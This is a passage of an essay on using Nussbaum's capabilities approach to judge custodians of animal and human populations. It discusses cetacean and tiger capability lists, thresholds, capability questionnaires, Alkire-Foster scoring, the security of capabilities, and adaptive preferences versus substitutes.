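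The list below combines these sources. It mainly covers bottlenose dolphins, belugas and orcas, the species aquariums most often keep. There are around ninety species of whales and dolphins, and a careful judge would write a separate list for each.

1. *Life.* Being able to live out a span that is normal for the species. The figures differ enormously, from the bowhead's two centuries down to the harbour porpoise, which seldom reaches twenty.
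2. *Bodily health.* Being able to stay healthy, which includes being free of illnesses that come from chronic stress. Marino notes that a United States government inventory of marine mammals gives perforated ulcers and gastritis among the causes of death.
3. *Bodily integrity.* Being able to travel and dive, safe from harpoons and capture. Belugas in open water can cover thousands of kilometres in a few months and dive to between 600 and 1,000 metres. Orcas often swim fast in one direction when they are not hunting, and dive in unison, so they probably do not travel only to find food. White adds living in a natural environment.
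4. *Senses, imagination and thought.* Being able to perceive and think in what White calls a "truly cetacean" way. For dolphins and other toothed whales this includes echolocation, which is finding things by the echoes of one's own calls, in surroundings where there is something to find. Some dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, carry sponges while foraging, a custom that they learn from one another. The symbols that trainers have taught to captive dolphins and belugas do not belong here, for the same reason that sign language does not belong on a list for apes.
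5. *Emotions.* Being able to form attachments and keep them. A beluga mother stays closely bonded with her newborn and with an older calf, and these threesomes join others in large nursery groups.
6. *Practical reason.* Being able to plan and direct one's own life. Dolphins plan ahead, and in one experiment they could indicate how sure they were of the right response. Marino concludes that whales and dolphins are keenly aware of how their lives are going, which is more than such experiments can establish.
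7. *Affiliation.* Being able to live in the kind of society that the species forms. Resident orcas in the Pacific Northwest live in families that descend through the mother. The families make up pods, the pods make up clans, and the more closely related two groups are, the more alike their dialects. Some families matter more than others in holding the wider network together, so one orca cannot simply replace another. A tank of unrelated orcas provides company but not this.
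8. *Other species.* White's list has no such entry, and the evidence for one is thin. *Towards a New Paradigm of Non Captive Research on Cetacean Cognition* (2015) describes "lone sociable dolphins", wild animals that regularly seek out or accept human company. Some are orphans that have lost their group, so people may be making up for missing dolphins. It seems safer not to count this as central.
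9. *Play.* Being able to play, alone or with others.
10. *Control over one's environment.* Being free, in White's words, "from another species governing one's life". Nussbaum asks for less: respect for the animals' territory, and people to represent their interests in politics.

White's list requires natural surroundings and freedom from government by another species, so it rules out captivity before anyone has looked at a particular whale. No aquarium is a natural environment, however large, and every aquarium governs its whales. The second requirement would also rule out a sanctuary that fenced off a bay for whales unable to survive alone. Aquariums may well deserve to fail the test, but they should fail because of what their whales cannot do, which Nussbaum's weaker wording leaves to be investigated.

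The Shark Bay dolphins show why facts about behaviour do not settle what goes on a list. Males there cooperate in twos and threes to keep a fertile female with them, and belong to larger groups of four to fourteen that compete with other groups for females. Marino thinks these may be the most complex social relationships described outside our own species. But biologists who studied the alliances reported that the males often hold the female by force. The cooperation belongs under affiliation, but the coercion violates the female's bodily integrity, and it takes an ethical judgement to protect one and not the other.

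Marino hopes to avoid such judgements by basing flourishing on a species' evolutionary history rather than on "anthropocentric opinion". But that history includes coercion. Marino also counts social competition and escaping from danger among the needs of whales and dolphins, so a custodian who took this literally would have to expose them to predators such as sharks.

The Canadian law, passed in 2019, made it a crime to keep whales and dolphins in captivity or to breed them there, with exceptions for rescue, licensed research and animals already in tanks. By Bourgeois's count, about twenty members of Parliament and senators argued from what captive whales cannot do, such as swim long distances, dive deep, forage and live in their own social groups. They did not cite Nussbaum, but Bourgeois takes them to have reasoned as she does. Their speeches show that lawmakers find such a list easy to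 understand. They are weaker evidence for Nussbaum's theory, because many of the same speakers also said that the whales suffered, and a utilitarian could support the ban for that reason alone.

The scientists who testified also disagreed with each other. Some, including Andrew Trites and David Rosen of the University of British Columbia, thought that captivity need not be cruel if it served research, conservation or education and met the animals' basic needs. The two sides seem to have disagreed more about how much of a wild whale's life a whale needs than about how wild whales live.

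### A panel ranks the needs of tigers

Jake Veasey, an animal welfare scientist, has developed a method for working out which parts of life in the wild matter most to an animal. Veasey (2019) applied it to elephants in *Assessing the Psychological Priorities for Optimising Captive Asian Elephant (Elephas maximus) Welfare* and concluded that husbandry guidelines did not accurately reflect their psychological needs. Veasey (2020) applied it to the Amur, or Siberian, tiger, the widest-ranging of the cats, in *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?*

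In 2018 twelve panellists met for two days at Korkeasaari Zoo in Helsinki, which was planning a new tiger enclosure. They came from three zoos that kept Amur tigers, a conservation group working in the Russian Far East and an animal welfare organisation. Veasey had drawn up a list of about two dozen behaviours and mental processes. The panel reviewed and agreed the list, then rated each item from 1 to 5 on up to twelve criteria.

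Seven of the criteria concerned life in the wild: how much the behaviour affects survival and reproduction, how risky it is, how much time and energy it takes, and how widespread and frequent it is. Three concerned motivation, including how strong and how innate the drive is. The last two, based on research with captive animals, concerned how much an animal benefits from expressing the behaviour and how much it suffers harm if it can't. An algorithm weighted the ratings and combined them into a score. The method assumes that the more a behaviour mattered in evolution, the more an animal will want to do it, and the worse it will feel if it can't.

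Foraging, which the panel defined as seeking opportunities to get food, scored highest for adult tigers. The four behaviours that a tiger needs to survive, in a zoo or the wild, were all in the top five. Walking, exploring, chasing prey, marking territory and making choices scored nearly as high. Swimming and bathing scored lower than zoo practice would suggest, since husbandry guidelines typically require a pool.

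Veasey also compared five behaviours involved in hunting and eating (mean score 78.05) with five that are largely mental, such as learning and problem solving (mean score 76.25). The difference was not statistically significant, and Veasey concluded that the two groups are equally important. That conclusion is too strong, because with only five items in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

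An earlier review of twenty carnivore species by Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason offers better support. It found that the distance a species travels each day in the wild best predicted how much its captive members paced, although Clubb and Mason had expected species that depend on hunting to do worst in captivity. But captive tigers don't lack walking, since they can cover up to 19 kilometres in six hours, while wild Amur tigers average 13.5 kilometres in a whole day. Veasey thinks they miss the searching, navigating and deciding that go with travel in the wild. If so, a tiger's list should include being able to explore and search a territory, because a pacing tiger would satisfy an entry that only mentioned walking.

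This method still relies on expert opinion rather than measurements of tigers. *Welfare Assessment Tools in Zoos* groups it with Delphi methods, which collect and reconcile experts' judgements, usually over at least two rounds, and are useful when research on a species is scarce. It helps someone writing a list mainly by making experts explain why a behaviour is central. It does not show which behaviours are good. Chasing prey scored high, but none of the twelve criteria took the prey into account. A ranking can also mislead a custodian into providing only the top few items, although Nussbaum does not let one capability make up for another.

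### Who decides which capacities are good?

In *Nussbaum on the Animals*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Mandle (2006) accepts that people can evaluate human capacities but doubts that they can even begin to do so for animals. Nussbaum had written that a tiger's capability to kill small animals has no intrinsic ethical value, but that it may matter that the tiger can use its predatory nature and so avoid the pain of frustration. Mandle sees why killing is bad for the small animals, but wonders whether that is reason enough to deny its value for the tiger. He also suspects that if the tiger's frustration is what counts, dignity no longer plays a part in the argument. Will Wilkinson, commenting on the post, called Nussbaum's whole procedure a projection of her own sentimental reactions.

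Other readers suggested instead that an animal suffers if it cannot live the life it evolved to live, but this has the same drawback as Marino's proposal. They also suggested going by what the animal prefers. That works fairly well for wild animals, but a captive animal's preferences may have adapted to its cage.

Nussbaum answers in *Frontiers of Justice* that the list need not protect a capacity to harm others unless the creature cannot flourish without it. This keeps the lion's killing of cubs off the list. But hunting is then an odd case, because it gets on the list only if the predator would be frustrated without it, while free movement is on the list even for an animal that does not miss it. Mandle is therefore right that frustration decides the tiger's case, at least when the capacity is described narrowly as killing, but he has not shown that it decides the other cases.

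The objection makes little difference for most entries. Wild dolphins seek company, evolution has equipped them for it, they do badly without it, and it rarely harms anyone, so company would be on their list under any of these tests. The tests give different results mainly for predation and some kinds of mating. A writer can mark those entries as disputed and give the reasons, so that a judge can check whether the verdict on a custodian depends on those entries.

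### Why the species sets the standard

Nussbaum thinks that a child loses more than a chimpanzee by never learning a language, even if the two have the same abilities. Her example in *Frontiers of Justice* is Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and is the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha has no community of apes to join, so Nussbaum considers some access to language part of a dignified life for her.

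Nussbaum makes a similar argument about Bear, a dog who could no longer use his hind legs. He was not in pain, but he needed a special wheelchair to move without dragging himself, because moving around is part of how a dog lives. If the standard had been what Bear could still do unaided, nobody would have owed him the wheelchair. This is a good reason to judge custodians by a species norm, since if the standard fell with the individual's abilities, a custodian who had stunted an animal would owe it less.

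But animals of one species differ. *Majestic tigers*, a study of personality in Amur tigers, begins by observing that anyone who spends much time with several mammals of one species is likely to notice different personalities. These differences are a small problem if the entries are opportunities, since a dolphin that likes to be alone loses nothing by being able to join a group. T. J. Kasperbauer raises a harder problem, arguing that Nussbaum's norm does not capture latent abilities, such as a chimpanzee's ability to learn signs. A chimpanzee who had grown up signing with people might lose a great deal if they all left. The best answer is probably to treat the species list as a minimum. A judge could then add items for a particular animal, but could not remove any on the grounds that the animal is less able.

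It is also unclear how large a group should supply the norm. Some Amur tigers range over more than 2,500 square kilometres, while a Bengal tiger may use as little as 16. Clubb and Mason used a single figure of 48 for all tigers, which Veasey thinks did the Amur tiger a disservice. Orcas also vary by culture, with some populations eating fish and others hunting seals. The norm should often come from a population with a shared way of life rather than the whole species. The risk is that a zoo could then treat its own captive animals as such a population and take its standard from them.

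### Populations that their keepers have changed

For dogs, it seems reasonable to write a list that describes a good life with people instead of using a wolf's list. *Frontiers of Justice* rejects the idea that domestic animals are prisoners whom people should set free, calling it a "romantic fantasy." Many domestic animals evolved alongside people and could not flourish in the wild, and some, such as border collies, need training to flourish at all.

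A commenter on Mandle's post pointed out that people have bred most of the animals they keep to have capacities that suit human needs, and can change those capacities again. If the norm is based only on the animals as they are now, a custodian can lower the standard it has to meet by breeding animals with weaker capacities. Farmers have bred meat chickens that grow so heavy that many of them walk badly, and under such a norm these chickens would have little claim to be able to walk.

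Nussbaum's distinction between basic and internal capabilities can help here. An orca born in a tank has the innate faculties of a wild orca, even if it has never learned to hunt or to use its family's dialect. Fossils suggest that bottlenose dolphins have not changed in at least 10 million years, according to Marino, and a few decades in aquariums will hardly have changed their nature. These animals lack internal capabilities because of their keepers. The wild norm still applies to them, even if some could not now survive release. Dogs are different because their innate faculties have changed over thousands of years with people.

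Keepers can also add to a form of life. Nussbaum mentions that dolphins have occasionally learned from humans to stand upright on their tails, then returned to the wild and taught other dolphins to do it. She knows of no ape that has done this with signs. She objected to parlor tricks because they do nothing in the animal's own life, and that objection no longer applies once wild dolphins stand on their tails among themselves.

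A list for meat chickens is harder to write because breeding has worsened their basic capabilities. A judge could write one list for the chickens as they are and another for their ancestors before intensive breeding. For every entry that appears only on the older list, the custodian would have to justify leaving it out by showing that the living animals would gain nothing from the opportunity. A wolf's winter range can be left off a spaniel's list because the spaniel would gain little from it, but walking well should stay on the chickens' list because a chicken that struggles to reach its water would gain a lot from it.

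### Who writes the list

Nussbaum offers her list of human capabilities to the people it covers, and they can argue with it, which whales can't do with a list written for them. In a passage that Mandle quotes, Nussbaum admits that we are "relatively ignorant" of what a good life is for each sort of animal, and "strongly biased" in favour of our own power interests.

The Helsinki panel shows how such a bias could enter without anyone intending it. Zoo professionals dominated the panel, which was meant to help a zoo design an enclosure. Veasey regrets that it didn't include more experts on wild tigers, and warns that a panel made up mostly of experts on captive animals can skew the results for particular behaviours, though the two kinds of expert tend to agree overall. Veasey's main recommendation, that zoos will usually do more for a tiger by giving it things to think about than by making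 its enclosure slightly bigger, is convenient for zoos that are short of land. It may also be right, and Veasey doubts that even the best existing enclosures satisfy a tiger's mind as travel in the wild does. But we can't tell from the scores alone how much they reflect tigers and how much they reflect the experience of people who keep tigers.

A custodian that writes the list sets the standard others will judge it by. It can pass by leaving out whatever it does not provide, and it may do so sincerely if it has only seen the animals in its own care. For animals, the obvious precaution is to have people who study the species in the wild and are independent of the custodian write the list and publish their reasons for every omission.

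A people can write its own list, as the Yawuru did when they chose their indicators. *The Legal Status of Whales* accepts that local groups should define their own goals "within limits" set by international human rights law, and that Western nations which impose goals on others are likely to be condescending and obtuse. A custodian could likewise insist that the list protect every member, including those whom the leaders ignore, and leave the rest to the people.

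For people, who writes the list also matters for a reason that does not apply to whales. A custodian more intelligent than the people in its care might write a more accurate list than they could, but imposing that list on them would deny them practical reason, which an accurate list has to include.

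## Setting thresholds and scoring a population

A list of capabilities cannot be used to judge any case until someone decides how much of each is enough. An orca in a tank can swim, and a prisoner can talk to other prisoners, but few people would say that the orca moves freely or that the prisoner has a full social life. Nussbaum therefore asks for an "ample" level of each of her ten capabilities.

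### Why plenty of one thing cannot make up for another

Nussbaum rejects any exchange rate between capabilities, such as a number of extra years of life that are worth one vote, because capabilities differ in kind. Many ways of scoring a society need such a rate because they add everything into one total, in which long lives could offset a rigged election. Nussbaum also doesn't let a government compensate for a shortfall with money.

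Nussbaum accepts that governments sometimes have to make tragic choices. Sen thinks nobody can rank the options in these cases, but she replies that one may be clearly better than the other and still wrong someone. A custodian may therefore choose the less harmful course, as with the condors, but the ban on trade-offs still applies to the verdict, so the judge records the shortfall.

Recording a shortfall in one capability, without letting gains in another offset it, gives people a reason to look for a way to fix it. Nussbaum describes poor parents in India who kept their children out of school because the family could not live without the children's wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and almost wiped out illiteracy. An economist might have asked instead how much schooling to give up for how much food. If the state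 had counted food as making up for missed schooling, it might have seen no problem to solve.

Mark Stein, a utilitarian, objects that Nussbaum's thresholds would commit a society to spending enormous sums on people whom the money barely helps. He adds that she offers no principle for choosing between people who are all below a threshold. She does suggest moving people closer to the threshold immediately and starting with capabilities that strengthen other capabilities, as education often does. That still leaves many hard budget decisions, so Stein has a point there. His objection matters less when judging a custodian, because the judge has to find out which individuals are below the threshold and can leave others to decide what to fix first.

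### Where to draw the line

Nussbaum leaves the exact level of each threshold to each nation, mainly to its constitution, courts and legislators. Nussbaum (2014) describes the list as a blueprint, with comparative constitutional law in mind. The level should be "aspirational but not utopian", high enough to secure what people's dignity requires but low enough that a nation can reach it with effort.

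For some capabilities, the threshold is equality. A country that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them, even if it gave everyone several votes. Nussbaum thinks religious freedom also requires equality, and that schooling may come close. But a decent, ample home may be enough even if the neighbours have a bigger one. This distinction matters when a custodian treats its population unequally. If a state let only half the families on a reservation vote on its rules, the other half would be below the threshold even if officials listened to them kindly.

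Nations can revise their thresholds through ordinary politics, and sometimes need to because people can be slow to see what a capability requires. Nussbaum points out that for many centuries people did not understand that a woman's right to refuse sex with her husband was a crucial part of bodily integrity.

Nussbaum has not decided whether poor nations should have the same thresholds as rich ones. A lower threshold for a poor nation seems disrespectful to people who happened to be born there. A single threshold would require transfers from richer countries and might deny each nation a say in setting its own. *Nussbaum's political liberalism* examines her view that nations should set their own thresholds alongside her claim that all of them currently fail. Both could be true, since a nation can break its own constitutional promises. But if every nation could set its thresholds as low as it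 liked, some would surely pass, so the claim that all fail makes sense only if there are limits on how low a nation may go. Nussbaum does say that nations may differ only within limits.

Custodians need stricter limits on how they set thresholds than citizens who will live with the thresholds they set. A zoo sets the threshold for its tigers and spends less if it is low. It could also claim that a higher one would be utopian on its budget. In *Normative Choices*, a guide to the value judgements involved in measuring poverty, Alkire, Foster and colleagues cite Sen's warning that a lack of public money is no reason to redefine poverty. By the same reasoning, a zoo that can't afford more land should report that its tigers are below the threshold and that it lacks the money to help them, instead of lowering the threshold.

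The social scientist Ian Gough suggests another way to set the threshold. His *Lists and thresholds* (2003) compares Nussbaum's thresholds with those in the theory of human need that he developed with Len Doyal. In practice, Doyal and Gough base theirs on the best level that any society has reached. Someone judging a preserved population could similarly use the level that healthy members of the kind have reached without a custodian, which would at least keep the custodian from choosing the baseline.

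According to a review of *Creating Capabilities* in Public Discourse, Nussbaum neither specifies her thresholds nor argues that they are a valid principle of justice. Any threshold can also seem arbitrary, because someone just below it is hardly worse off than someone just above it, yet only the person below counts as wronged.

Many verdicts don't depend on exactly where the judge sets a threshold, although no argument will show that it belongs at exactly one point. Belugas in open water dive to at least 600 metres, so a pool ten metres deep fails whether the threshold is 50 metres or 500. A fenced bay 200 metres deep would pass at 50 and fail at 500, and the judge should then say that the verdict is uncertain. Economists check poverty figures in much the same way. Alkire and colleagues describe how two of them recalculated a global index with other cut-offs, such as a flush toilet or water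 piped into the home, to see whether countries' rankings changed dramatically. The complaint about unspecified thresholds is a fair criticism of Nussbaum's book, but a judge assessing one population can state and defend each threshold.

### Asking people what they are able to do

After setting the thresholds, the judge has to find out whether each individual meets them. Opportunities are harder to observe than behaviour, because they include everything a person could have done but didn't. Lorimer, Lorgelly and colleagues note that researchers have found it hard to observe this whole set directly. Researchers usually ask people about their opportunities instead.

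*Operationalising the Capability Approach as an Outcome Measure in Public Health* (Lorgelly, Lorimer and colleagues, 2015) describes OCAP-18, a questionnaire built on Nussbaum's list. Lorgelly and her colleagues started from an earlier survey by the economist Paul Anand and others, which had more than 60 questions sorted under Nussbaum's ten headings. They used focus groups, interviews and a statistical analysis of 1,048 earlier responses to reduce it to 18 questions. OCAP-18 has three questions each for affiliation and control over one's environment, one each for life, practical reason, other species and play, and two for each of the other headings.

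The researchers tried to word the questions to measure opportunity. For instance, they changed "I respect, value and appreciate people around me" to a statement about being *able* to do so. Other items cover whether people are free to decide for themselves how to live, can meet friends and relatives, and can influence decisions about their local area. But some still measure outcomes, such as how often a person has lost sleep over worry in the past four weeks. The parent of a new baby might also lose sleep, without having lost any capability that a government owes them.

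In October 2007 the team posted the questionnaire to 1,000 addresses in Glasgow. Only 18.6% of eligible households replied, and another 18 people answered in interviews, bringing the total to 198. The team weighted each question equally and added up the answers, for a maximum score of 18. Among the 166 people who answered everything, scores ran from 3 to 17.75, with a mean of 12.44. People with household incomes below £10,000 averaged 10.73, and those above £40,000 averaged 13.94.

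To test OCAP-18's validity, the team compared its scores with those from the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, and found a correlation of 0.576. Squared, that is about 0.33, so health scores account for about a third of the variation in capability scores. OCAP-18 therefore seems to measure something besides health. But the correlation doesn't show that the rest reflects opportunity, since some of it could reflect mood.

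Many respondents also had trouble with the language of capabilities. The team asked the 18 interviewees whether they valued being able to do something more than actually doing it. Sixteen valued being able to express their views more than expressing them, and fifteen said the same about influencing local decisions. Only ten preferred the opportunity for love and support from family and friends, while seven preferred actually having it. The sample is so small that this is only suggestive, but Nussbaum's preference for opportunity may fit politics better than family life.

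The team dropped questions about contraception, abortion and fertility treatment because it considered them irrelevant to public health in Glasgow. Anyone judging a custodian should restore them, because custodians often control breeding. Researchers can adapt the questionnaire in this way. For example, in *Operationalising the capability approach for outcome measurement in mental health research*, Simon, Anand and colleagues changed four questions for people with mental illness and added one on access to activities or employment.

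In a separate project, Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast developed a shorter questionnaire, ICECAP-A, which they published in 2012 after interviewing adults about what mattered in their lives. It asks about five things: feeling settled and secure, having love and friendship, being independent, achieving things, and enjoyment. For each, people choose one of four levels, from full capability to none. In a later survey of British adults, the answers varied with people's health and circumstances mostly as the developers had predicted. To weight the answers, the developers used best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst features of a described life. ICECAP-A is quick to complete, but it doesn't ask about political control or safety from assault, so people could score well while lacking both, and these are among the easiest things for a custodian to withhold.

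Adding up the answers to either questionnaire also breaks Nussbaum's rule against trade-offs. Someone with full marks on OCAP-18 except for influence over local decisions would score 17 out of 18, which looks excellent. A judge can still use the separate answers, but with some caution, since people who have grown used to confinement may honestly overrate what they can do. Animals can't fill in either form, so the judge has to rely on observing their behaviour and on what the custodian's arrangements allow.

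### Counting shortfalls

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a way to score a population without letting good results offset bad ones. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which compares deprivation across countries, uses their method. *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, sets out the steps, which a judge can apply to capabilities as follows.

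1. For each item *j*, set a cut-off *zⱼ* and compare it with the level *xᵢⱼ* that individual *i* has reached. If *xᵢⱼ* is below *zⱼ*, record a shortfall, *gᵢⱼ* = 1. Otherwise *gᵢⱼ* = 0.
2. Give each item a weight *wⱼ*, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Add up the weights of the items on which the individual falls short. This is the individual's deprivation score: *cᵢ* = Σⱼ *wⱼgᵢⱼ*.
4. Choose a second cut-off, *k*. An individual fails if *cᵢ* ≥ *k*.
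5. Count the individuals who fail, *q*, and divide by the size of the population, *n*. This gives the headcount: *H* = *q*/*n*.
6. Average the deprivation scores of those who fail. This gives the intensity, *A*.
7. Multiply the two: *M0* = *H* × *A*.

*H* is the share of the population that fails, and *A* is how much those who fail lack on average. *M0* combines the two, and *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement (Revised and Updated)* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) suggests reading it as a measure of "unfreedom".

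Steps 1 to 3 are consistent with the ban on trade-offs. Once an individual has reached a cut-off, going further above it changes nothing, so extra years of life can't offset a lack of political control. But the choice of *k* can bring trade-offs back. If *k* is set at two shortfalls, an individual with only one counts as doing well, and the calculation leaves out that shortfall as if doing well enough on everything else had made up for it.

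### A population that scores 76 per cent

Suppose a state keeps 1,000 people in a settlement, and a judge scores them on five items, each weighted 0.2: life, bodily health, play, affiliation and control over their environment. None of the residents has a say in the rules, so all 1,000 fall below the threshold for control. The state houses 200 of them away from their families, so those 200 also fall below the threshold for affiliation. Everyone meets the other three thresholds.

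Eight hundred people therefore have four of the five items, and 200 have three. On average they have 76% of the items, which sounds respectable. The Alkire-Foster method gives very different results depending on *k*:

| An individual fails if short on | *k* | *H* | *A* | *M0* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any item | 0.2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| at least two items | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| at least three items | 0.6 | 0 | none | 0 |

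If one shortfall is enough to fail, everyone fails. The 800 people with a score of 0.2 and the 200 with a score of 0.4 average 0.24, so *M0* is 0.24. If failing takes two shortfalls, only the 200 fail, each with a score of 0.4, so *M0* is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If it takes three, nobody fails, *M0* is 0, and the population passes, although nobody in the settlement is better off.

Nussbaum holds that anyone below any threshold has a claim of justice, whatever else they have. Her view therefore requires the strictest rule, which economists call the union criterion, under which a single shortfall is always enough to count a person as deprived. This means *k* can't be higher than the smallest weight on the list. If *k* were higher than the weight of control, for example, a person short only on control would score below *k*, and the judge would count that person as doing well enough. Alkire and colleagues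 generally prefer a less strict rule, but they accept this one when each deprivation is a terrible human rights abuse and the data are highly reliable.

Data are often unreliable, and the strictest rule magnifies errors. Suppose a judge scores each person on ten items, with an independent 5% chance of wrongly recording a shortfall on each. About 40% of people with no real shortfall would fail. Raising *k* would remove most of these false alarms, but the state in the example, which withholds the same single item from everyone, would also pass. It is better to check each recorded shortfall again before counting it.

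Alkire and colleagues also warn that the strictest rule often classes a very large share of a population as poor. *H* is then of little use for comparing custodians, because most of them will score close to 1. *M0* still distinguishes between them. If the state reunited the 200 people with their families, *H* would stay at 1, but *M0* would fall from 0.24 to 0.20. The judge can also break *M0* down by item to see what most needs fixing. In the original settlement, control accounts for 0.20 of the 0.24.

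*M0* also has a weakness, because it depends on the length of the list. If the judge added five items that everyone in the settlement already had, and gave all ten equal weight, *M0* would halve to 0.12 and the average share of items secured would rise to 88%, but *H* would still be 1 under the strictest rule. A custodian could improve its *M0* by padding the list with things it already provides, so a judge should always report *H* beside it.

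In *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, Permanyer and Riffe criticise the counting method for ignoring how deprivations interact. Losing both family and a say over the rules may be much worse than the two losses taken separately, because relatives could have organised a protest together. Under the strictest rule, these interactions don't affect who fails, since one shortfall is enough. They can affect whom to help first, but *M0* doesn't help decide that.

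### Capabilities that may not last

The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue in *Disadvantage* (2007) that people should be able to count on keeping their capabilities. Nussbaum accepts the point and illustrates it with Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. A loan from her brothers gave her opportunities for work and health care, but they could call it in, or turn her out of the house, at any time. A loan from SEWA, an organisation for self-employed women, made her more secure, because she could keep up the payments as long as she worked regularly.

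Insecurity does harm even if the loss never comes. People who may lose their home next month can't sensibly plan a career around it, and they may hesitate to quarrel with whoever could evict them. Wolff and de-Shalit worked with new immigrants in Britain and Israel, and found that security about the future mattered enormously to whether they could use and enjoy their other capabilities. But security also depends on people's actual circumstances. Nussbaum remarks that a government would not make people secure by bewitching them into believing they were. For the same reason, an animal's capabilities can be insecure if its zoo may run out of money, even though the animal doesn't know this.

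The judge can record this by adding a security test to each item, asking who could take the capability away, on what grounds, and whether the individual or an advocate could challenge the decision. Nussbaum mentions constitutions that are hard to amend, but says they help only where people have access to the courts and good reason to trust the judges. No capability is perfectly secure, so security needs a threshold too. If *sᵢⱼ* is how securely individual *i* holds item *j*, and *tⱼ* is the minimum, the judge records a shortfall when *xᵢⱼ* is below *zⱼ* or *sᵢⱼ* is below *tⱼ*.

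Calculating *M0* twice, once for what people have today and once for what they hold securely, is more informative. Poverty researchers already do something similar when they apply a second set of cut-offs to the same items to identify the most destitute. Suppose that 500 of the 800 people in the settlement who are short only on control get their medical care under a contract that ends next year, with nothing to replace it. Bodily health counts as a second shortfall for them in the second calculation, so *M0* is 0.24 for what people have today and 0.34 for what they hold securely. The difference of 0.10 is the share of all the items that people have now but can't rely on keeping. If everyone in the settlement held everything only through the state's goodwill, all five items would be insecure and the second figure would be 1.

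## Telling real capabilities from substitutes and contentment

The evidence used to score each capability can be misleading in a preserved population. Its members may be so used to a loss that they don't seem to mind it. The custodian may also have arranged an activity that resembles a capability on the list without providing it. A judge who misses either problem will wrongly conclude that the population has been preserved well.

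### A dolphin that has only known a pen

*Animal Capabilities, Ethics, and Law*, the Balzan Foundation's outline of a research project that Nussbaum leads, describes a captive dolphin that knows only a small pen, without the company of a large group. The dolphin may feel no pain about this, but it has lost its characteristic form of life, "which it would prefer if it knew it".

The dolphin's preferences have adapted to its pen. Nussbaum's human example of such an adaptive preference is a woman brought up to believe that good women do not go to university or take part in politics. She will very likely feel no pain at being excluded. Nussbaum thinks people limit their wishes like this to avoid pointless longing.

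In *Working with and for Animals*, Nussbaum points out that pain can be a poor measure of welfare, because an animal that has lost a little may notice and suffer, while one that has lost nearly everything may never miss it. Complaints would then rise with deprivation up to a point and fall after that, so a judge can't tell from a lack of complaints alone whether conditions are very good or very bad.

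Deep deprivation may still leave other traces. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on fur farming for the European Food Safety Authority. Mink in barren cages spend more of their waking time inactive than mink with plenty to do, and they investigate new things more readily, even unpleasant ones. Researchers interpret this as boredom, and the signs faded within 2 to 12 days once mink had a more complex environment. A mink can apparently be bored without any idea of what it is missing. So Nussbaum may overstate how completely a deep loss is hidden, although a custodian could perhaps relieve the boredom with toys without remedying the loss.

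The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It gives people the impression and enjoyment of eating, talking to friends and so on, while they do nothing. Nozick predicted that most people would refuse to be connected, because they want to do things and not only experience doing them. If so, even perfect satisfaction leaves out something people value, and a custodian can't show that it has preserved them well just by showing that they are happy. The prediction is less certain for people who have spent their whole lives in the machine. They might refuse to leave simply because people tend to prefer what they know.

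A custodian could abuse the argument that this refusal is just another adaptive preference. If contentment never counts as evidence, a custodian can dismiss any preference it dislikes, including a wish to be left alone. Some women have thought about university and decided against it, and they could reasonably resent being told that they don't know what they want.

Nussbaum has a partial answer, because she wants people to have opportunities but be free to decline them. The remedy for the excluded woman is to open the university and let other women persuade her that it might be worth attending. This approach works less well when a new option destroys an old one. A dolphin released into the sea may die there, and a road to the city may empty a village whose older residents wanted to stay. A sensible rule is to believe people who say they are content if they know the alternatives and could take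 them up, and to investigate further if the custodian has kept the alternatives closed.

### The tiger and the weighted ball

In *The Moral Status of Animals*, Nussbaum describes a tiger at the Bronx Zoo that needed an outlet for its predatory powers. Giving it a live gazelle would have been cruel to the gazelle, so the zoo gave it a large ball on a rope, whose weight and resistance represented the gazelle's. Nussbaum writes that the tiger "seems satisfied". She considers such solutions the most ethically sound wherever predators live under direct human control.

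Nussbaum explains her reasoning more fully in an essay for The New York Review of Books, using cats as an example. One could describe a cat's capability narrowly, as killing small birds, or broadly, as exercising its predatory capacities and avoiding the pain of frustration. Nussbaum prefers the broad description. She argues that a cat inherits a general tendency it can express in more than one way, and that all creatures who share a world have to restrain some of their behaviour. Cat owners provide a toy or a scratching post, just as parents steer a child's aggression into competitive sports. She would change her mind if overwhelming evidence showed that cats were miserable without killing birds, but she says the evidence does not show this.

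Mandle wondered how anyone could tell whether the ball was "a worthy substitute or an insult to its dignity". Almost any arrangement passes if the capability is described broadly enough. Being able to find, catch and eat prey is broader than being able to kill gazelles, and being able to use one's strength against something that resists is broader still. The ball provides that last capability. If the capability is described only as "being free of frustration", a sedated tiger passes too.

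Nussbaum rejects substitutes that frustrate the animal, so one that leaves it pacing or miserable has clearly failed. But a tiger that has only ever had the ball may be satisfied for the same reason as the dolphin in its pen, so its satisfaction is weak evidence that the ball is good enough.

Harm to others is a better limit because it explains why anyone should look for a substitute. A gazelle has a strong claim not to be killed for a tiger's exercise. Nobody has a similar claim against a dolphin having company, so a custodian that gives it a mirror instead can't use this excuse. The judge should also count any harm that the substitute causes. The San Diego Zoo said in 2020 that it fed its leopards mostly ground meat, and occasionally rolled some into balls and hid them for the leopards to find. Nussbaum objects that this moves the suffering from the hunt to a factory farm, where visitors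 don't see it, and would prefer lab-grown meat.

A judge can also ask whether the activity has real effects. A leopard that searches well finds food, but wrestling the ball doesn't affect the tiger's dinner. If Veasey's panel was right to rank seeking food highest for tigers, the hidden meatballs preserve more of what matters in hunting than the ball does, even though the tiger doesn't have to struggle with them. Play is an exception, since it needs no result beyond itself. If the ball is a good toy, the judge can credit it under play and still record that the tiger has no way to search for food.

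Nussbaum is right that a zoo need not supply live gazelles, but her argument supports broadening the description of the tiger's capability only as far as needed to prevent harm to the prey. A tiger can search for food, follow a scent and tear at a carcass without chasing a live animal, so a custodian that also withholds these activities needs a separate reason.

### What mink will pay for a pool

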